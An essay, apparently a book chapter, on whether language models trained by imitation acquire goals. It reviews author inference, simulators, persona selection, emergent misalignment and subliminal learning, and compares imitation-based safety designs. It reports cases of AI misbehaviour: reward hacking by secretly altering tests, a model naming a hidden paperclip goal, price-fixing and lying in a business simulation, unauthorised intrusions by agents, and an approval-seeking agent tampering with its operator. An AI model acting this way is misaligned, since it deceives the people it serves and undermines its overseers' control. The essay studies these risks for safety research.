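A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, is the largest case of imitation learning. It learns from novels, recipes, court judgments, advertisements and millions of arguments on internet forums, whereas a robot's demonstrations usually come from one room and a handful of tasks. The writers it imitates had very different aims, and many were arguing with each other.

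Suppose two documents in the training data both begin "The new bypass will change this town". One is a petition by residents and the other is a brochure from the construction firm. A model that blended the two writers would produce a second sentence that neither would have written. To predict either document well, the model has to estimate from the words so far who is writing and why, because documents rarely come with anything like the command that told Codevilla's network where its driver was heading. It then has to stay consistent with that estimate. A base model has no single demonstrator whose goal it could adopt. If it has picked up goals, it has picked up a huge number of conflicting ones, and the text so far has to determine which of them affects the next sentence.

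### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy problem to test whether training a network to predict text is enough to make it infer the text's author. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally large groups: A-believers, who accept one set of statements, B-believers, who accept a different set, and a third group who accept both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

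The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network wrote did not. Of these, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer, and 36% mixed the two sets. A probe of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time, which is about as accurate as the evidence allows. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both will open with five statements from a single set one time in 16, and can't then be distinguished from an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe both write a third of the articles, so even a perfect guesser would be wrong about one time in 48. When Andreas set the network's initial internal state to the average for A-believers, 89% of what it wrote fitted an A-believer.

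He argues that larger models do something similar, sometimes forming a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions that then affects the text they produce. One of his examples is a network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product and matched the star ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. Setting that unit to an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. In another study, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, and the model never produced an instruction to pour it out. None of these networks had been trained with reinforcement learning.

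Andreas's evidence about goals, as opposed to liking a product or believing that a beaker is empty, comes from a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, gave true answers to about 38% of them. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they were better at imitating misinformed people. GPT-3's figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

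This shows that a description of a writer can change the text a pure imitator produces about unrelated matters. It is weaker evidence that the model represents what the writer *wants*, because Professor Smith is presumably well informed as well as honest. Prompts describing an expert who means to deceive and an ignorant person who means to help would separate the effect of the writer's knowledge from the effect of the writer's intent.

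Base models can also infer specific things about a writer. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes an informal test in which the base version of GPT-4 had to identify who wrote some comments on a web forum. It gave one author a probability of about 92% and another about 6%. A reader replied that the first author was easy to identify because they had posted more than 11,000 comments on the site.

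Andreas cautions that the experiments show narrow slices of beliefs and intentions, not general-purpose representations of them. He also points out that planning programs often search for as long as a problem requires, while a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps partly overcomes this limit, but in the models he discussed, those steps took up space that was also needed to describe the person being imitated.

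### A simulator and its characters

In September 2022, janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, published an essay called *Simulators*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the essay argued that GPT is a simulator, which is different from the types of AI that earlier theorists had imagined, such as agents that pursue goals and oracles that answer questions. A simulator is more like a set of physical laws than a creature that lives under them. Given the start of a story, GPT predicts how it would probably continue, and the story may include people who plan, bargain and lie. Those characters have goals, but the simulator doesn't share them and would produce a character with the opposite goals just as readily.

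If a base model is an imitator of human writers, no goal should persist when the prompt changes. The model also shouldn't try to keep a character from disappearing when a scene ends. Training would not have favoured this, because the model never chose its own training text.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can generate a reply claiming to have thought of an object when it has not settled on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that also fits. On their account, the model produces a range of possible characters and refines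 that range as the dialogue goes on. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor in a scripted play.

Andreas makes the same point about beliefs. A model begins a document without committing to a particular author, and each word it produces narrows down who the author could be. The same mechanism misled the chauffeur's imitator, which turned left by chance and concluded that it must be going to the station. In fiction, no author is the correct one, so the narrowing only makes the story consistent. The narrowing could matter a good deal when someone uses the model to carry out a long task. If the model happens to write one careless step, the most likely author of the record so far is a careless person, so the next step should be a little more careless too.

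The simulator reading and the writer-inference reading mostly agree, but they differ slightly on where the goals are. To continue a crime novel in which a burglar plans a break-in and a detective catches him, a model has to predict both the burglar, who wants to escape, and the novelist, who wants him caught in the last chapter. A model that predicts well would let the burglar escape as often as novelists do, however cleverly he plans, whereas one that had taken on his goal would let him escape more often. We could test for this by counting how often burglars escape in the model's endings, although too many escapes might only mean that the model is bad at predicting how novels end.

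The simulator reading is only partly reassuring. It assumes that the network has learned only to predict, so it can't rule out an inner optimiser of the kind that Krueger and others worried about. A character's plans can also have effects outside the story. If engineers connect the model's output to an email account, a fraudulent email written in character can harm its recipient as much as one from a human fraudster.

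### One character made permanent

AI assistants behave much more consistently than base models. An assistant asked the same question a hundred times shows the same polite, knowledgeable personality each time. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this is because post-training selects one character, which they call the Assistant, from the many that the base model can produce, and then refines it. They work at Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, and they say the basic idea isn't new.

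The theory predicts, more directly than the other two readings do, that training the model to give a certain reply will make the Assistant generally more like the sort of person who would give it. It also predicts that the Assistant will resemble characters in the original training text, including ones nobody intended it to resemble. When the researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, it continued by saying that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard example of a bad goal in writing about dangerous AI.

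Research on models' internal activity gives the theory some support. Other researchers found a direction in this activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant, and pushing the activity the opposite way seemed to make the models stop identifying as assistants. The base versions of those models already had this direction, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Anthropic describes the Assistant as a character that post-training makes central, and says that even the people shaping it don't fully know who it is.

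Marks and colleagues also directly compare a base model with the assistant made from it. The prompt is a message from a user who is about to flip a coin. The model will have to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

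A good predictor should treat heads and tails as about equally likely, and the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically did. After post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks, including versions that swapped heads and tails.

This looks like steering towards a preferred outcome, because "heads" leads to the task the Assistant prefers. The model was writing the user's words at that point, so the preference affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, it may have learned to predict texts in which the Assistant gets the outcomes it prefers, or the Assistant's traits may simply affect everything the network writes. One could test for steering by changing the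 message so that the user will do the poisoning task herself whatever the coin shows. A model that is only avoiding the task should then give heads and tails equal odds, although one that dislikes poisoning in general would not.

Outside conversations, the finished models mostly still behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network always pursues its own aims and only pretends to be the Assistant. There were exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it received the opening of an anthrax recipe without this formatting.

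### When copying one thing changes others

Most post-training mixes imitation with RL, so it is hard to tell which one caused a trait. Two experiments from 2025 are useful here because the researchers added only imitation training.

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code by writing code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. About 20% of the trained model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were hostile or dangerous, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples didn't turn hostile.

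Marks and colleagues think persona selection predicts this. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so training on the examples acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is decent, and that a decent assistant would insert an unrequested security hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 90, so after two examples they are about 8 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the security hole, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds don't change.

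The calculation also implies that after 6,000 examples the model should assign a probability of 1 to the Assistant being malicious, but most of its answers were still harmless, which does not fit this picture. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that training on examples is only updating on evidence. Another group found better support for the theory inside GPT-4o. They could increase or decrease the hostile behaviour by adjusting one feature of the model's internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona". The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

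GPT-4o had already been trained with RL, so it wasn't a pure imitator at the start. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model from the Qwen family, which suggests that earlier RL isn't necessary. But hostile answers alone don't show that the trained model has harm as a goal. To test that, someone would have to give it several ways of causing harm, block the one it picks, and see whether it tries another.

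The other experiment is harder to explain in terms of characters. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, to predict the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a different teacher, one trained on insecure code, made some students hostile, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

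No reader could tell from the lists of numbers that the teacher model favored owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, and it did not appear when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt. So the lists don't seem to contain a hidden message that any capable model could read.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights that the teacher and the student both start with. The teacher takes one small training step in a direction $d$ that makes it fonder of owls, and ends up at $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$. Its outputs on the number task also shift slightly, by about $\varepsilon J d$, where $J$ is the matrix that says how much each weight affects each output. The student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the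 teacher's. Gradient descent moves it in the direction $\varepsilon J^{\top} J d$. To see whether this takes it the same way as the teacher, multiply the two directions together:

$$d \cdot \left(\varepsilon J^{\top} J d\right) = \varepsilon \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Unless the product is zero, a small enough step also increases the student's preference for owls, whatever inputs the researchers use for the imitation.

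For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as identical networks with two weights, both zero. Each network's preference for owls is the sum of its weights, and the numbers it writes depend only on the first weight. Training the teacher to like owls raises both its weights to 0.1, so its preference is 0.2. The student is trained only on the teacher's numbers, and matching them raises its first weight to 0.1. Its preference for owls is now 0.1, half the teacher's, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. If a differently built student produced numbers using a third weight that had no effect on its preference for owls, copying the teacher's numbers would leave that preference at zero.

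The theorem covers one small training step by a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Real training takes thousands of steps, so the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. The student in the owl experiment was GPT-4.1 nano, a released assistant that had already been through post-training. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier trained without RL. They trained a student network only to copy some meaningless extra outputs of its teacher on pictures of random noise, and it learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits.

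A copy can therefore acquire a trait that its training examples don't display. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators compares the copy's behaviour with the demonstrator's, but the copy could match the demonstrator perfectly on number lists and still acquire its preference. A base model can't pick up a human writer's preferences in this way, because people don't share weights with a network. The danger arises when developers train one model on text from another with the same initial weights, which is a cheap way to get more training data.

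### Persistence, maps and rhymes

None of this measures how hard a language model tries to reach a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does, by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved if it had used all of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

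One of the tasks is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.2 cm, judging by its skill at measuring single blocks, but its towers average 15.9 cm. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain it could have made, which is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

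Most of the eight models scored below 1, usually because they took too few measurements. They all took fewer when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across the tasks and in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

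Imitation would produce the missing measurements, just as a lack of motivation would. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* notes that a clone gathers information as often as its demonstrator did, whatever the clone itself needs to know. If people who write about stacking blocks usually describe measuring each block once, a faithful imitator will do the same. In principle, RL corrects this, because an agent that acts on bad information gets less reward. But Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would discourage taking twenty measurements. All eight models were released assistants from companies that use RL in post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how a pure imitator would score. The models date from early 2025 or before.

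*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also examined the internals of a model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason before it answers. The model had to navigate a grid with walls, one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in computer games. If so, an association learned from the text it had imitated was interfering with the goal it had been given.

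The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but usually showed the model and its goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from a bad map rather than indifference to the goal. But some of these matches could be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so a random wrong move would sometimes be correct on an inaccurate map.

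Probes could also partly decode the model's plans. Just before the model moved, they predicted its next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it started to reason, they predicted all of its next five steps correctly about 7% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. But there is no good evidence that the model uses these representations. When the researchers altered its internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

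There is better evidence that a language model uses a plan when it writes verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The intended last word therefore affected the words before it.

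Claude 3.5 Haiku picks words that lead to a planned rhyme, and picks different ones when the planned rhyme is changed. This fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale. It is also what an imitator of poets would need to do, because a poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses her earlier words to suit it, and a model that guesses the rhyme will predict those words better. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training with RL, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning. There is some evidence from GPT-J, a base model. Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that its internal state at one word often contains information about the next few words, but they didn't show that the model chose the earlier words for the sake of the later ones.

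### What reinforcement learning adds

Cloning rewards a model for writing what a person would have written next. RL on a programming task rewards it when the program passes its tests, whatever the model wrote on the way. RL can therefore make behaviour that is rare in humans common in the model. Suppose that when human programmers can't fix a bug, 99% of them admit it and 1% secretly change the test so that the program passes. A perfect imitator also cheats 1% of the time on bugs it can't fix. If developers then add RL with a reward of 5 for passing the tests and the usual penalty for departing from the imitator, the odds of cheating rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the model cheats on 60% of these bugs.

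Marks and colleagues suggest that the resulting goal could belong to the Assistant, a character who has come to care a lot about passing tests. But RL can also make the model act as if it had a goal that none of its characters has. In their example, the base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It may learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so neither character lies, but the user is still misled.

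Marks and colleagues expect most of the goal-directed behaviour of current assistants to come from the Assistant character, because the base model can already portray people with goals, and adapting one of them is easier than building a new kind of agent. But networks that start from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through RL, without training on any human games. RL can therefore produce skilled pursuit of an outcome without an existing character to adapt. Whether it does so in language models probably depends on how much of it developers use. Marks and colleagues didn't have the impression that their theory got worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they think it could in future. In its own summary, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure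 whether post-training also gives them goals of another kind.

Because current assistants have been through post-training, their impressive or alarming behaviour is weak evidence about pure imitators. When researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied to its suppliers. It may have been playing a ruthless businessman from its training text, or reinforcement learning may have taught it to do whatever raises the score, or both. The cause is similarly unclear in the cases disclosed in 2026 in which AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation, since those agents had also been through post-training.

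Comparing base models with the assistants made from them would help, but it is hard to do fairly. A base model doesn't take instructions, so to make it do a task, someone has to write the beginning of a document in which a person does the task. That document supplies both a goal and a level of competence. If the base model then gives up early, it may be portraying someone who gives up early. A better comparison would make two assistants from one base model, training one only on records of people doing tasks and the other both on those records and with RL on the same tasks. Experimenters could then move the goal while each assistant stacks blocks or crosses a grid.

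Base models also imitate human writers less exclusively than they used to, because their training text now includes a great deal about AI assistants and a good deal written by them. Researchers found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a base model's training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A base model trained today therefore imitates earlier assistants as well as people. If RL gave those assistants goals, the new model can learn to portray assistants with those goals without any RL of its own.

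## How designs based on imitation should be classified

Several researchers have proposed imitation as a safety measure, a way to get useful work from an AI without giving it goals that could conflict with ours. Whether such a design counts as goal-directed depends on the definition, so the label alone is of little use to an engineer. Four narrower questions are more useful. Where does the system's goal come from? If the person behind the goal changes her mind, does the system change with her? Does it have reasons of its own to stay switched on or gather resources, beyond those it copied? Does more capability make it imitate more accurately, or make it better at achieving some outcome?

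A frozen clone of the commuter keeps whatever goal it took from her recordings, adds no subgoals of its own unless training produced an inner optimiser, and improves only in how closely it copies her. Each of the other designs differs in at least one of these ways.

### Copying people at a keyboard

Before Michael Cohen and Hutter wrote their defence of imitation, Cohen asked other researchers whether it might be enough just to imitate humans. He imagined a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer. Engineers show them images, videos and other files, and record what they type in response. A network learns to type as the group would, and the engineers freeze it once they are satisfied. They can then run a great many copies of it, at speeds much faster than human thought. Cohen hoped the copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

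The copies' goals come from the household. If the real people later turn against the project, the frozen copies won't know unless someone tells them. In a variant that Cohen also considered, a real person steps in whenever the program is unsure what she would do. She doesn't remember what the program has been doing, so she has to read its notes first. Wei Dai concluded that a perfect imitator would act like someone with amnesia who relies on notes to find out what she was working on, and Cohen agreed.

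An accurate copy of a person would also take on people's instrumental subgoals. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth considers the limiting case, a computer emulation of somebody's brain, and thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. But if the original made it work constantly for no reward, it might try to escape and take over the original's life. So a designer who copies people also has to treat the copies in a way people would tolerate.

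### Choosing what a person would approve of

Paul Christiano proposed a different design, the *approval-directed agent*. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is how good the human operator would consider the action on reflection. A conventional goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function $U$ that its designers wrote down.

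Suppose the commuter could save four minutes by cutting through a hospital's ambulance bay. An agent whose only goal is to arrive early would cut through. Her clone would stay on the road because she always did. An approval-directed car would also stay on the road, but because it would predict that she'd disapprove of the short cut if she thought about it. If it found a harmless short cut that she had never noticed, it would take that one, and the clone wouldn't.

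Dai asked whether this was just imitation of a human who thinks faster. Shah thought the two were very similar, and compared this to imitating an unusual person who deliberates for a while before every action. Christiano himself had once said that the only reason to prefer approval to plain imitation was that copying someone's behaviour may be harder than doing the same task in a very different way.

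Dai then argued that approval-direction is much riskier than the narrower kinds of imitation, because the agent searches for the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 actions, and its predictor mistakenly gives a disastrous one the top rating. An imitator that takes this action only as often as people do will almost never take it, but the approval-directed agent will take it every time. Shah replied that if human approval is unsafe, human behaviour should be unsafe too, and an imitator would copy it. Dai answered that people consider a few ordinary options and pick one, so they don't search hard enough to leave the range of actions where their approval can be trusted. Dai's argument is stronger, because Shah's reply doesn't address the agent's search.

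The action may also change the person who rates it. Suppose the agent could tamper with its operator, Hugh, so that he approves of tampering. As he is, Hugh would rate tampering at 0.1 and doing nothing at 0.9. After tampering, he would rate them at 1 and 0. If the agent thinks it will tamper with probability $p$, and predicts the ratings of whichever Hugh will then exist, the expected ratings are

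$$\text{tamper: } p + 0.1(1-p), \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0.9(1-p).$$

Tampering scores higher when $p$ is above 4/9 (about 44%). The agent therefore behaves well or tampers depending on which it expects to do. Designers can avoid the problem by defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened. Limiting the agent to a small set of actions also helps, since fewer of them are likely to be attacks on Hugh.

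MONA, which David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), is a recent relative of this design. At each step the agent gets a reward for any immediate result, plus a rating from people of how sensible the step looks for the long term, and it learns to maximise the sum for that step alone. Ordinary RL rewards a step that secretly prepares a later cheat if the cheat succeeds, whereas MONA rewards the preparation only if it looks sensible to the raters. The agent still tries to score well, but it has little reason to gather resources for later unless people approve of that.

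### Copying a person who has help

A copy of one person can do only what that person can do. In repeated *amplification*, another of Christiano's ideas, engineers therefore train an AI to imitate a person who has AI assistants. The first assistant imitates Hugh working alone. Hugh then works with ten copies of it, and the engineers train a second assistant to imitate the whole team's answers. Hugh next works with ten copies of the second assistant, and so on.

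If everyone at every level works for an hour, the second assistant imitates 11 hours of work, the third 111 and the fourth 1,111. Each assistant only imitates, but it imitates something more capable than the previous assistant. Becoming more capable therefore makes it better at both imitating and achieving goals.

Errors can also accumulate. If each of those 1,111 hours independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, at least one almost certainly does, so the design depends on the people and copies higher up noticing. Cohen had a more practical worry that if the real Hugh always ends up as the manager, the assistants get no new examples of lower-level tasks, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager.

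The goal still comes from Hugh, who sets each task. If he changes his mind, he can ask for something else, and the assistants pass the new request down to the extent that they copy his willingness to follow instructions. But their copy of his deeper attitudes stays as it was in the last round of training.

### Taking one of the better copied actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is a compromise between copying and maximising. It starts with an imitator's probabilities for each action and a score for how useful each action would be. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the imitator's probability, then picks one at random in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. When $q = 1$, it is the same as the imitator. As $q$ approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that the imitator might take.

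Nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. Write $P(a)$ for the imitator's probability of an action, $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's, and $c(a)$ for any cost that is never negative. Discarding the rest can't make a surviving action more than $1/q$ times as likely, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

At $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times the imitator's. If the imitator does £2 of damage per action on average, the quantilizer does at most £20 on average. If the imitator takes an action once in a thousand times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in a hundred, whereas a pure maximiser might take it every time.

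The limit applies to a single choice. If the quantilizer chooses ten times, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. Choosing one complete plan at the start keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then can't select again as events unfold. The limit is also relative to the imitator, so it is of little use for comparing the agent with the human if the copy is poor. Cohen liked quantilizers a lot but wanted to know whether the idea could be extended to several actions and to an approximate copy.

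A quantilizer does pursue a high score on whatever measure its designers set, but it chooses among actions a human might take. If gaining money would raise the score, it will favour the actions that gain more money.

### Systems that only start from imitation

Once a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward and starts planning for it, the system has reasons to protect itself, whether or not the person it learned from protected herself. Dai pointed out that the field still counts this method as imitation learning. Shah added that engineers often want the inferred reward only to reproduce the person's performance, and don't expect it to work in new situations. If the system keeps inferring the reward while it acts, as in an assistance game, its goal can change as the person's goal changes.

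Reinforcement learning that starts from an imitator also ends up selecting for results, and a penalty for departing from the imitator does not reliably prevent this. How far ahead such a system looks depends on its reward. A system rewarded for a ten-minute task has less reason to seek lasting power than one rewarded for a year's profits.

In Yoshua Bengio's proposed *Scientist AI*, one part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system isn't meant to act or to imitate people. If asked whether a new bypass will cut traffic, a text predictor gives the answer that somebody would probably write, whereas a Scientist AI would treat texts such as a residents' petition or the builder's brochure as evidence about what will happen to the traffic.

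Bengio hopes it could also check other AIs by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Its training gives it no outcome to bring about, but it still has to decide what to think about, which is an old worry about oracles. Anyone could also make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would probably make the most money and then taking that action. The combined system would pursue the goal of the person asking.

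| Design | Where its goal comes from | Follows a change of mind? | Own reasons for instrumental subgoals? | More capability makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen imitator of people | The people in the recordings | Only if its inputs carry the news and it learned to respond | None by design, but it copies theirs | A better copy |
| Approval-directed agent | The operator's predicted ratings | Yes, if the predictions take in the news | Few beyond the current action, except influencing the rating | Better at finding actions that rate highly |
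| Repeated amplification | The person who sets the tasks | New instructions at once, deeper attitudes after retraining | None by design, but errors may add some | A better copy of a more capable team |
| Quantilizer | The designers' score | Only if someone changes the score | Yes, within the limit set by $q$ | A better achiever, within the same limit |
| Inverse RL with planning | The inferred reward | Only while it goes on inferring | Yes | A better achiever |
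| RL started from an imitator | The demonstrators at first, then the reward | Only if the reward changes and training continues | Yes, especially if the reward covers a long period | A better achiever |
| Scientist AI | The user's questions | Yes, through new questions | None by design | A better predictor |

### Whether a pure imitator can be capable enough

The designs that are easiest to call safe may be too weak to compete with other designs. Dai raised this concern about Cohen's household. A chess program trained by RL can ignore how people think, but an imitator has to reproduce the person, including biases and mistakes that don't help with the task. Dangerous agents could therefore arrive first. Cohen replied that such an agent would need to understand people's strategic reasoning to take over the world, so it might not have such a head start.

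Wyeth nevertheless thinks imitation is the easiest route to *alignment*, meaning an AI that wants what its user wants. Any aligned AI must have a detailed model of the user's values and also care about them, and getting it to care in exactly the right way is surprisingly hard. An imitator needs only the model, because a faithful model of a person, when run, already pursues her values as she does. Engineers could run it faster as computers improve, and it could work on the remaining safety problems as a researcher people have reason to trust.

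Wyeth doesn't claim that imitation with today's large networks would be safe by default. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he accepts Yudkowsky's point that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person, so training might produce something smarter than the person it imitates. He wants to make the prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the person's brain activity. The first recordings would be recent enough to nearly reveal her next action. Engineers would then supply older and older ones, so that the network would have to learn how she decides. They would also start with an untrained network, which probably wouldn't end up much smarter than the person even if the precautions fell short. Wyeth admits that the result would be considerably less capable for its cost than a large model with RL added.

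Steven Byrnes thinks the drawback is far worse than that, because people keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A frozen imitator that copies what someone can do at one time doesn't thereby copy how she got better.

Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It uses a network to help search through possible moves, updates the network's weights based on who won, and repeats this over millions of games. Copying AlphaZero at one stage of its training is easy, but Byrnes asked Wyeth to imagine a harder task. Engineers stop AlphaZero's chess training at a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and train an imitator on its whole history up to that point. Byrnes asked whether the frozen imitator could continue improving by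 itself to 3,500, a rating at which the usual formula predicts a score of about 99.7% against a 2,500-rated player. Byrnes was sure it could not, and Wyeth at first agreed.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation learning can't, in practice, teach a model to learn continually. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find AlphaZero's learning algorithm and run it, but a real one has to use fixed weights to reproduce the effects of millions of updates to another network's weights. He thinks a language model can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate Joe's progress over that month in a way that would extend to years of work in a field nobody has written about.

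A language model can learn from what it reads and keep notes, and Byrnes proposes an experiment to test how far this learning can go. Train a model on text that never mentions linear algebra or anything derived from it, then let it read a linear algebra textbook without changing its weights. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Every sentence in the textbook links one unfamiliar idea to another, and the model has only a fixed number of processing steps per word it produces to make sense of everything it has read. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that baffled her in the first week is easy by the tenth.

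A critic answered that whatever the model writes is fed back in at the first step, so the model could work out one idea, write an explanation suited to itself, and use that explanation to reach the next idea. This removes the fixed limit on how long a chain of reasoning can be, but the explanations might not be good enough, and the critic thought present models were bad at producing them. He suggested that RL could teach the skill, but then the model would no longer be a pure imitator. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

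Wyeth's best answer is that an imitator needn't be frozen. Future methods might train it to run a learning algorithm of its own, with real changes to its weights, so that it learns as the person does. Given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero played, he thought a future imitator could reach 3,500 after all. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, if engineers already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one and used imitation to find the right member. But searching among learning algorithms is so expensive that even ambitious searches cover about 100 bits of choices, roughly the information in 12 characters of text. (He also asked why, if it did work, one wouldn't just run a million copies of Joe at 100 times his speed. Wyeth doubted that anyone could faithfully imitate a person for a thousand years. At that speed the copies would get there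 in ten.)

Byrnes makes a strong case that a frozen imitator can't replace a person who spends years developing a new field. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or will stay weak. A frozen imitator could still do a lot of good or harm with what people already know.

Wyeth's imitator has a different problem if it succeeds. Learning as people do would make it powerful enough to matter, but would also make it less like its original, and it might end up wanting things that she doesn't. The warden who took a job for the money, for example, came to care about the birds because he went on learning. Wyeth expects such drift, and says that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to stay aligned with her.

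### A lighter rule for imitators

Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term. They think governments will have to restrict the spread of long-term planners, and they don't want burdensome rules for safer algorithms to delay those restrictions. The advice is sensible if regulators can tell imitators from planners.

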